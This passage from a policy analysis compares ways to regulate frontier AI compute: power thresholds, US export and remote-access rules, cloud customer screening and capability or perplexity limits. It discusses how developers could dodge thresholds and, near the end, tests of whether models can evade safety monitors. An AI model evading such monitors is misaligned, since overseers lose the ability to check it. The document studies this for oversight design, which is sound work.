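An operator that lost this status would lose easier access to new chips, but the loss would not in itself shut anything down. In 2025, for example, the bureau removed the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix from the list under the older, general version of the program. It gave 120 days' notice and said it would license supplies for existing production but not for expansion. A similar freeze would hurt a data center more with each new generation of chips.

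In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the program as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, that revision split the status the program grants into two kinds. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a "universal" authorisation to build almost anywhere, while others could get a "national" one for specified locations. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it. The split is therefore probably gone, which would leave something close to the program of October 2024. More operators may now want the status, because the November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an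 exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

### A licence that depends on the customer

The November 2026 rule also amounts to a limited operating licence for data centers outside the United States. Since 2009, the bureau had held that export law did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not have imported. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if they know the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

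The duty can also arise after delivery. Morrison Foerster point out that if a data center that bought its chips for other customers later starts to supply that much compute to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Sites that were already doing so when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. To use the exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is computing, which is unusual for a site rule.

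Both American trade instruments depend on the supply of controlled chips. An operator that used only chips outside US jurisdiction would not need either kind of permission. Nor would it need permission for analog chips, if the exporter could show that they had no TPP and so fell outside the export category.

| Instrument | Trigger | Purpose | Must the operator say what its machines compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
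| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | Energy | No |
| Singapore's capacity awards | New data center capacity | Energy, land and economic value | Not as a test of AI risk |
| US environmental reporting bill | More than 50 megawatts, and used for AI | Environment | Only enough to show that the site is an AI data center |
| US Data Center Validated End User program | Operator seeks controlled chips without a licence for each shipment | Trade and security | Yes, in outline |
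| US remote access rule | More than 12 million TPP for companies from embargoed countries or Macau | Trade and security | Only to claim an exemption |

### How much training fits in 50 megawatts

Suppose a site draws 50 megawatts and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. The site then holds 50,000 ÷ 1.4, or about 36,000 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the developer achieves 40% of it, the chips together perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

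This is just above the 10²⁶ threshold in the US state laws and twelve times the EU's threshold for models. So 50 megawatts happens to be a sensible threshold if a developer trains on H100s for about three months. But if chips did ten times as much work per joule, the same run would need only 5 megawatts, and the operator would not have to report anything under the 50-megawatt bill.

Part of that change has already happened. A GB200 GPU is two and a half times as fast as the H100 in this example at 16 bits, and five times as fast at 8 bits, but needs only about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the data center's other power use. The table shows the power required to complete the same run in 100 days, assuming the developer achieves 40% of peak performance in every case.

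| Hardware | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | about 36,000 | 50 megawatts |
| GB200, 16-bit | about 14,000 | about 29 megawatts |
| GB200, 8-bit | about 7,000 | about 14 megawatts |
| Any chip with ten times the H100's work per joule | depends on the chip | 5 megawatts |

A developer can also stay below the threshold by taking longer. A 40-megawatt site full of H100s would finish the run in 125 days. The developer could also divide the machines between sites. In the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, each site would need 7 megawatts, or 140 megawatts in all, and no site would reach the bill's threshold unless some of them counted as connected.

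The trigger in the remote access rule responds to better chips in the opposite way. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it would take about 760 of them, drawing just over 1 megawatt, to reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. If TPP per watt rose tenfold, a site could reach it while drawing about 100 kilowatts, less than one of today's GB200 racks. A TPP trigger tracks the amount of computing but works only for chips that the formula can score, while a megawatt trigger works for any chip but becomes a less accurate measure of computing as chips improve. A legislator could guard against both problems by imposing the duty on any site that exceeds either limit.

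Supporters of power thresholds can fairly reply that developers have so far spent their efficiency gains on larger training runs. If that continues, the most capable models will still come from very large sites, and a 50-megawatt threshold will continue to cover them. But it will increasingly miss developers who use much smaller sites to train models about as capable as last year's best. A threshold in megawatts may therefore last for years if the rule is meant to watch whoever is furthest ahead. It will work less well if the aim is to know about every model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger starts at a fixed level of capability and the power needed to reach that level keeps falling.

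The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as chips improve. The EU's threshold of 500 kilowatts is already low enough to cover sites with much more efficient chips. If chips did ten times as much work per joule as the H100, a site drawing only 500 kilowatts in total could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to cross the EU's separate threshold for models. The site would still appear in a European register if its operator filed.

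### Ordinary data centers and ambiguous power use

A threshold of 500 kilowatts also covers many data centers unrelated to frontier AI, including those of banks, universities and web hosts. That is tolerable if they only have to file a short annual form, but the threshold would be a bad basis for licensing, because officials would spend most of their time on irrelevant sites and a web host might wait months for permission to add a row of servers. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from compute governance, partly to protect privacy.

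A regulator could look for AI hardware by measuring power draw per rack. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, compared with perhaps 5 to 10 for a rack of ordinary servers. But this rule would again depend on the hardware, because a more efficient chip might do the same work with less power per rack. The purpose test in the US bill avoids that problem by requiring operators to say whether their sites do AI at scale, and a regulator can at least punish a false answer. A sensible compromise would be to require a short report from every site above a low threshold, and a licence only for sites that declare large-scale AI work or are found to be doing it during an inspection.

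Power readings can't replace the declaration. As Ansari notes, power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training this way. That rate matters a great deal when few sites train frontier models. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 large sites do, and a test based on power use finds all 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 69 sites, 49 of which don't train frontier models. A regulator might use that list to decide which sites to visit, but could not suspend a licence on that evidence.

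Power use can also be too small to attract attention. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, well under even the European threshold. BLOOM was never dangerous, but its example shows that site rules suit the largest training runs and will miss some smaller ones that might be worth knowing about.

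### Building somewhere else

Operators can also avoid a site rule by building in another country. While Singapore's government was limiting new data center capacity, much of the demand went to Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. Distance matters even less for training than for most services, because no customer is waiting for a reply. A country that introduced strict licensing when others did not might therefore lose the sites and learn less about them than it would have from a simple reporting requirement.

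The objection is weaker against reporting, which costs an operator little compared with the price of a 50-megawatt site. It is also weaker while power is scarce, because an operator that needs hundreds of megawatts soon can't choose freely among countries, and a government with electricity to offer can ask for a lot in return. The United States can also regulate operators abroad through its control of chips, as it has done in Malaysia and Singapore. But that works only while the chips operators want are subject to American law, so it gives up much of the independence from hardware that was the reason to regulate the site.

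Even a complete register would often fail to identify the AI developers using a data center. In a colocation data center, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own machines. The landlord might truthfully name as its tenant a cloud provider that occupies the whole building and rents the machines to hundreds of customers. The landlord can measure the electricity used, but only the cloud provider knows who those customers are.

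## The case for screening cloud customers

Customer screening makes cloud providers responsible for checking their customers, whom they know because they have to bill them. A provider will have contracts, payment records and usage logs whether it rents out GPUs, TPUs or, one day, photonic chips. A regulator that gets its information from providers therefore needs to know much less about the hardware. The regulator also has few companies to deal with, since a small number own most of the world's AI compute.

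The idea of screening customers comes from banking. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied it to compute in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A larger team led by Heim developed it in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which treats providers as intermediaries between governments and developers. Providers would protect the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. Ansari reports that Heim's team considers the necessary data collection "highly feasible", because providers already log chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection.

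Screening also works better than site rules when training is spread over many buildings. The developer with 100,000 H100s at 20 sites would stay below a megawatt threshold at each one. But if one provider owned all 20 sites, its billing records would show one customer with 100,000 chips.

### Screening one customer

If a new company in Singapore asks a cloud provider for 3,000 H100s for 100 days, the provider first uses registration papers, an address and bank details to establish that the company exists, and checks it against lists of sanctioned organisations. It then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. They can be hard to find because they may hold their shares through other companies. If the founder owns half of the customer and a holding company owns the other half, an investor with 60% of the holding company indirectly owns 30% of the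 customer. Under the 25% threshold that the US government proposed in 2024, the provider would probably have to record both the founder and the investor.

Next, the provider asks what the compute is for. The customer can lie, but the provider can compare the answer with actual use, and a false answer is grounds to end the contract.

Ansari describes Egan and Heim's method for monitoring use. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. An H100 that achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 6.9 million chip-hours. The Singapore company would pass that threshold on day 97. A warning at half the threshold would come on day 49, giving the provider about seven weeks to ask questions and,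 if the law requires it, notify an authority.

This calculation depends on the chip. On GB200 GPUs, which are two and a half times as fast at 16 bits, the threshold would be 2.8 million chip-hours. The provider needs a conversion figure for each product it rents out, and there is no agreed figure for an analog chip.

The provider keeps the identity documents, the stated purpose and the usage logs so investigators can consult them later. The last step is to refuse service, which is easy at the start but costs both sides a lot of money if it stops a training run halfway. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the Singapore contract is worth $18 million. A provider with that much at stake has a reason to accept weak explanations, so screening probably needs penalties for providers that don't question customers.

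A customer can also go to another provider after being refused, or split the work among several from the start. If the Singapore company rented 1,000 chips from each of three providers, each would see it reach only about a third of the threshold, which would not trigger the warning at half. Ansari considers coordination between providers the main difficulty with screening. A public authority could collect usage totals from every provider and add them up by beneficial owner, but it would then hold far more information about private customers than any one provider does.

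### Working out what a customer computes

A provider can use chip-hours to measure how much a customer computes, but not to determine whether the customer is training a model, running one or simulating the weather. Providers can try to infer this from measurements of the machines, which is called workload classification. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They were built with the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of computing records, and used power consumption and network bandwidth for the whole cluster, along with memory bandwidth and accelerator core activity in each machine. The share of multiply-accumulate steps among all the instructions a chip carries out also helps to distinguish AI from other work.

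To screen customers, a provider only needs to classify the large ones, which it can identify from billing data. If 200 customers exceeded a usage threshold, a classifier with a 5% error rate would misjudge about 10 of them, and the provider's staff could phone all 200. The same error rate would cause trouble if the provider classified every job on its cloud.

The bigger problem is that the people whose jobs are in the dataset had no reason to hide what they were doing. As Ansari notes, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when customers split training across providers. The dataset also dates from 2021. Developers now do a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model spends long stretches generating attempts, and a classifier trained on older jobs could mistake those stretches for a finished model serving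 the public.

A classifier trained on GPU signals probably would not work on other hardware without changes. The MIT machines used Nvidia's V100 GPUs, and "core activity" on a V100 is a different measurement from its nearest equivalent on a TPU. The share of multiply-accumulate steps would also be less informative on a TPU, because TPUs do little else. But a customer who rents thousands of TPUs is almost certainly running neural networks, so the provider would mainly need to distinguish training from inference.

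On analog chips there may be no instructions to count, and on brain-inspired chips the amount of activity varies with the data. Network traffic might carry over better, because conventional training involves exchanging corrections at regular intervals whatever the chips are. But DiLoCo methods make these exchanges much rarer, so this signal could weaken even on GPUs.

A provider could deal with much of this by running known jobs on its new hardware and retraining the classifier. This is ordinary engineering for a company with a new type of digital accelerator, as long as someone does it before the regulator starts to rely on the results. The identity checks need no such work. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that makes a similar point, that screening depends on information about who the user is and what they intend, and doesn't require a compute threshold.

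### The proposal of January 2024

The first US attempt to make screening a legal duty covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of basic computing resources over a network. The Department of Commerce (2024) based its proposal on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, on malicious cyber activity, let the department require American providers to identify their foreign users, keep records on them and sometimes limit their access. Executive Order 14110 added AI training to the department's concerns.

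Each provider would have run a written customer identification program suited to its risks. According to the National Law Review, the program would have had to collect names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses customers used to access the service. The duty would have extended to foreign resellers of American services and to beneficial owners, defined as anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it.

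The proposal also required providers to report training runs when a transaction could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, such as social engineering or the remote control of an attack (Simpson Thacher, 2024). The definition referred to technical conditions as well as capabilities, but did not require any particular chip.

The proposal's legal basis was cybersecurity, but lawyers saw that it could also stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through the cloud. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* mentions public reports that these companies were training models through cloud data centers, on the same chips that the United States would not let them import.

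Commerce had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the older order still supported identity checks. When the government acted against remote access in November 2026, it used export law instead.

### The rule of November 2026

The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on the same problem, the Remote Access Security Act, by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). Before the bill became law, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that an interim final rule let the government skip the usual notice and comment beforehand. The public can comment until 19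 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. The bureau decides applications case by case. The requirement applies to anyone who exports or re-exports the chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, with "knowledge" of that use. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer if a company deliberately avoided the facts. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the data center's customers are.

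Whether a customer counts towards the total depends on where it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts, even if it has its own management and all its staff live in Singapore. An independent Singapore company founded by Chinese citizens does not count, and one in which a Chinese investor owns 30% probably doesn't either, although the 2024 proposal would have required a provider to record that investor. The Bureau of Industry and Security still expects data centers and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data center can't avoid it by selling through a reseller.

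The 12 million TPP limit applies to all such customers combined. Ten Chinese companies that each rented 80 H100s from the same data center would together exceed it. An operator near the limit therefore has to find out where even its small customers are headquartered.

The total also covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition would probably cover a provider that split a Chinese customer's training between two of its own buildings. It is less clear whether it would apply if the customer rented 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated providers and connected them with its own software. The customer would have 14,000 chips, enough for about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at the usual 40% utilization. But no provider would have networked its facilities with another's,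 and the providers might not know about one another.

Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so the bureau's main threat is to withhold further chips. Morrison Foerster also warn that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal, so an operator that stopped serving those customers last year may still be at legal risk.

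The exemption for commercial recommender systems makes some sense, because choosing videos or products poses little military risk, but it is hard to police. A Chinese internet company that runs a recommender may also develop language models, and it could rent chips for the recommender and use them for the language models. The workload classification Ansari describes wouldn't be enough to detect this, because companies train recommenders too, and some recent recommenders use the same transformer design as language models. An operator would need either a classifier that could tell recommender training from language model training or the right to inspect its customer's work.

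The rule's separate licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, exempts companies headquartered in the United States only if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The figure of about 760 H100s for 12 million TPP is consistent with an earlier White House estimate that equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Reaching 12 million TPP takes 300 GB200 GPUs, at 40,000 TPP each, or slightly more than four full racks.

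If each of the 760 H100s achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together they perform 3.04 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is roughly what Marin planned for its largest model, and about a quarter of the EU's threshold. A Chinese developer limited to that capacity would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit would therefore seriously hinder frontier training, unless the developer can rent the same amount from many places at once.

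TPP measures capacity, so the limit doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A data center would exceed it by renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company for one day, which is enough time for only about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. It would stay below the limit if it rented the company 700 for two years, which is enough for about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 500 times as much. A threshold in cumulative chip-hours, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would treat these two cases more sensibly. The drafters may have preferred capacity because an exporter has to know whether it needs a licence before it ships the chips.

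### Two ways to reach a provider

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule both require companies to identify their customers, but they bring those companies under US law in different ways.

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Exporters, and owners or operators of data centers abroad |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau |
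| Trigger | Having a foreign customer, for identity checks; training certain large models, for reports | More than 12 million TPP in total |
| What the company must do | Keep records and report | Get a licence |
| Basis of US authority | The provider is American or resells an American service | The chips are under US export control |

The procedure for identifying a customer is the same whatever chips the data center uses, but the 2026 rule requires it only if the data center has controlled chips. A French provider could escape the rule by replacing its Nvidia GPUs with chips free of American technology, or perhaps with analog chips that have no TPP. The 2024 proposal would have covered an American provider with any hardware, but not an independent French one with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs.

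Section 744.24 requires a licence for exports and for transfers within foreign countries, so the new rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. If a Chinese company rented such a chip from an American cloud provider, the 2024 proposal would at least have produced a record of the customer.

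A law that combined the two approaches could cover any provider that was American or used controlled chips. It would still need a trigger that worked on unfamiliar hardware, such as how much a customer spends. A provider can add up a customer's bills without knowing its chips' TPP. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s for 100 days costs about $4.6 million, but if the price of computing halved, the same money would pay for twice as much training. Like a threshold in megawatts, a spending threshold would work for any chip but would have to come down regularly.

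### What the industry objected to

Most of the published objections concern the 2024 proposal, and some would apply to almost any screening law. In the most serious legal objection, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to hand over customer records without legal process (SIIA, 2024). Those records include the names, addresses and payment details that the proposal would have required in reports on AI training. An executive order can't override a statute, so this objection could have defeated the reporting duty. But the Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, and providers could make consent a condition of renting a large cluster. Congress could also write an exception into the Act. Neither solution would satisfy people who think the government shouldn't have the data at all.

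The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the proposal ignored who has the customer's details. The owner of the machines may sell capacity wholesale to a reseller and never deal with the final user. A law could address this by requiring whoever signs the contract with the user to screen them, and by forbidding wholesalers to supply resellers that don't screen. The claim that providers know their customers is still weak here, because the company that operates the chips may not know who the user is when there are two or three resellers in between.

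Others doubted that the information would be of any use. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) points out that attackers routinely work through intermediaries, and that hackers might target the providers to steal the identity documents. This is a strong argument against checking every foreign customer as a way to stop cyberattacks, since an attacker may need only one cheap server for an hour, rented under a false name. The argument is weaker for frontier training, because a developer who needs thousands of chips for months has to sign a large contract and pay millions of dollars, which is much harder to do with a stolen identity. A law limited to customers of that size would also leave providers with far fewer documents to protect.

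Screening can also drive away legitimate business. Nanos and colleagues collected reports that, since the November rule, some data center operators with Chinese tenants have put their Nvidia hardware up for sale and lenders have suspended financing for such projects. It is too early to tell how much of this is due to the customer test, because the licences for the five countries came on the same day. Supporters of the rule would say that losing Chinese tenants was the purpose. But it would be a drawback for a screening law meant to make AI safer everywhere, because some of those tenants would move to providers with looser screening.

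The i2Coalition also said that the duty to report AI training gave providers no workable standard. Providers would have had to judge whether a transaction could result in a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, before the customer had trained it and usually without seeing the code. A threshold in chip-hours would be much easier to apply. But two customers who use the same number of chip-hours can train models with very different abilities, and their bills would not show which model was dangerous.

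## The case for triggers based on what a model can do

The most direct way to find out whether a model is dangerous is to test it. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent is just as dangerous whether its developer trained it on GPUs or photonic chips, and whether training took 10²⁶ operations or a tenth of that. This is the main argument for capability-based triggers.

Such triggers would also spare weak models that took a lot of computing from regulation. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls for oversight "commensurate with capabilities" and for minimal extra regulation of models about as capable as those available at the time. OpenAI was selling such models and would have benefited from this, but that doesn't make the principle wrong.

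### Four designs

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can help with a particular kind of harm. Testers might give two groups of biology students the same planning task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. They might also test whether the model can break into a copy of a company's network. These tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but each covers only one danger, and legislators have to anticipate it.

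A general score, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. A law could apply to every model that scores above, say, 148, but it would have to specify who calculates the score. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 model 147.1, while Anthropic's in-house version of the index gives it 149, so o3 would be exempt under Epoch AI's version and covered under Anthropic's.

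A law could instead cover any model that scores close to the current leaders. The threshold would then rise without any amendment. But the best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a law covering models within 10 points of the leader would stop covering today's leading model in about nine months, even though that model would be as useful to a would-be poisoner as before.

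The fourth design uses compute only as a first filter. Developers that use more than a certain number of FLOP must have their models tested, and the results determine their further duties. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) supports using compute thresholds in this limited way and considers them insufficient on their own.

The table gives a plausible arrangement for each design.

| Design | Who tests | When | What follows |
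|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | The developer, with a government institute repeating the most important tests | Before release and after major updates | Safeguards against the danger found, such as blocking help with pathogens |
| General score | An independent body using the same benchmarks for every model | Soon after training | General duties, such as a safety plan and incident reports |
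| Comparison with the leaders | A body with access to all the leading models | At release, then at regular intervals | General duties, which end if the model falls far enough behind |
| Compute as a first filter | The developer estimates FLOP; one of the bodies above then tests the model | Estimate before training, tests during and after it | Notification and security at first, heavier duties if the tests justify them |

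Hardware still affects capability tests indirectly, because a model can do more if it gets more attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a system once in 200 attempts on average, and the testers' budget pays for 10 attempts, which gives about a 5% chance of at least one success. If chips then do ten times as much work per dollar, the same budget pays for 100 attempts and the chance rises to 39%, with no change to the model. A law would therefore have to set a budget for the test, preferably in money, and require new tests as computing gets cheaper.

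### The EU's capability criterion

The EU's AI Act already has a capability criterion, which underlies its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 classes a model with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

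Because the Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. The Act treats this as an exception, and the developer must supply the evidence.

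The Act doesn't specify how far behind a model has to be to qualify for exemption. The best public model in early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index. A developer whose model scored 125 would have a strong case for exemption. One whose model scored 170 could truthfully call it inferior, but the model would be only about eight months behind at the recent pace of progress. If the Commission accepted that argument, it would have to exempt almost everyone except the leader.

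It is also unclear which model should count as the leader. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Lifland (2026) points out that Anthropic has an internal model with a score of 186.3. The definition doesn't mention release, so the Commission could reasonably use that model as the standard, but it would first need to know the score. Rivals preparing a rebuttal might not know it either.

The Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

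- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, in FLOP or estimated from cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach, with a high impact on the EU market presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users.

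Annex XIII's alternatives to FLOP would help if analog chips came into use, because the Commission could consider a training run's cost and electricity use without deciding what counts as an analog operation. But officials must learn of each model and decide whether to designate it, so Annex XIII can't fully replace an automatic threshold.

The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This is much quicker than amending the Act. California's law requires only an annual reassessment of its definition, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

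### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have been writing capability triggers into their own safety policies since 2023. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release and, at the higher "Critical" level, during development too.

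Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Its tests include early-warning thresholds below those levels to give staff time to prepare. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used similar thresholds for weapons and for the automation of AI research.

Under these policies, tests have sometimes failed to give a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. A law that applied only to models proven dangerous would not have required either company to act. Legislators who want the same caution would have to put the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU does above 10²⁵ FLOP.

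The companies also decide what to do about a test result, and they can change their minds. Anthropic had promised to hold back if it could not make a more capable model safe enough, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but a legal duty would still apply when competition made it expensive to follow.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

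In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This measure is somewhere between compute and a capability test. The comparison uses the base model, after pretraining (the long first phase of training on text) and before reinforcement learning.

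Suppose the test text has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss on each token is the number of halvings needed to get from 1 to that probability, so the losses are 1, 2, 1 and 2, and average 1.5. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss, or about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 1 and a perplexity of 2.

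Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's published scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its latest models. These must be losses, since perplexity can't be below 1. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

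OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, proposing that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

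Perplexity has two advantages over FLOP as a trigger. It is calculated only from the probabilities the model gives, so the type of chip doesn't matter. It also reflects better training methods. If a developer learned to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the compute, the model might fall below a FLOP threshold, but its perplexity would be the same.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

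| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that forbade losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. At the recent pace, 12 points is about ten months of progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

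Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. Developers might keep the most useful text out of pretraining and train on it afterwards, when it would no longer affect the official score. A limit could also make models less safe by pushing developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

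Independent evidence suggests that a perplexity limit would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, open-weight reasoning models (those whose parameters anyone can download) improve 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier overall. If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, from 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer so directly, because developers under a limit would put more effort into everything it didn't restrict.

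OpenAI's data also give some support to its proposal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Perplexity would therefore have been a poor guide to progress in 2024 and 2025 but a better one in 2026.

Mowshowitz also warns that scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and which text it uses for the test. A legal limit would need a common test text that developers hadn't trained on, and a measure per character instead of per token. Outsiders can't run the test through an ordinary chatbot because they need the base model.

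A low loss could reasonably bring a model under a legal duty, since it goes with at least a certain level of capability, but a high loss should not exempt a model, because o3 shows how much capability a developer can add later. Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify these measures. They would cover far more of what matters than a single limit does, but would be harder to turn into one legal threshold.

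### How fixed compute thresholds drift

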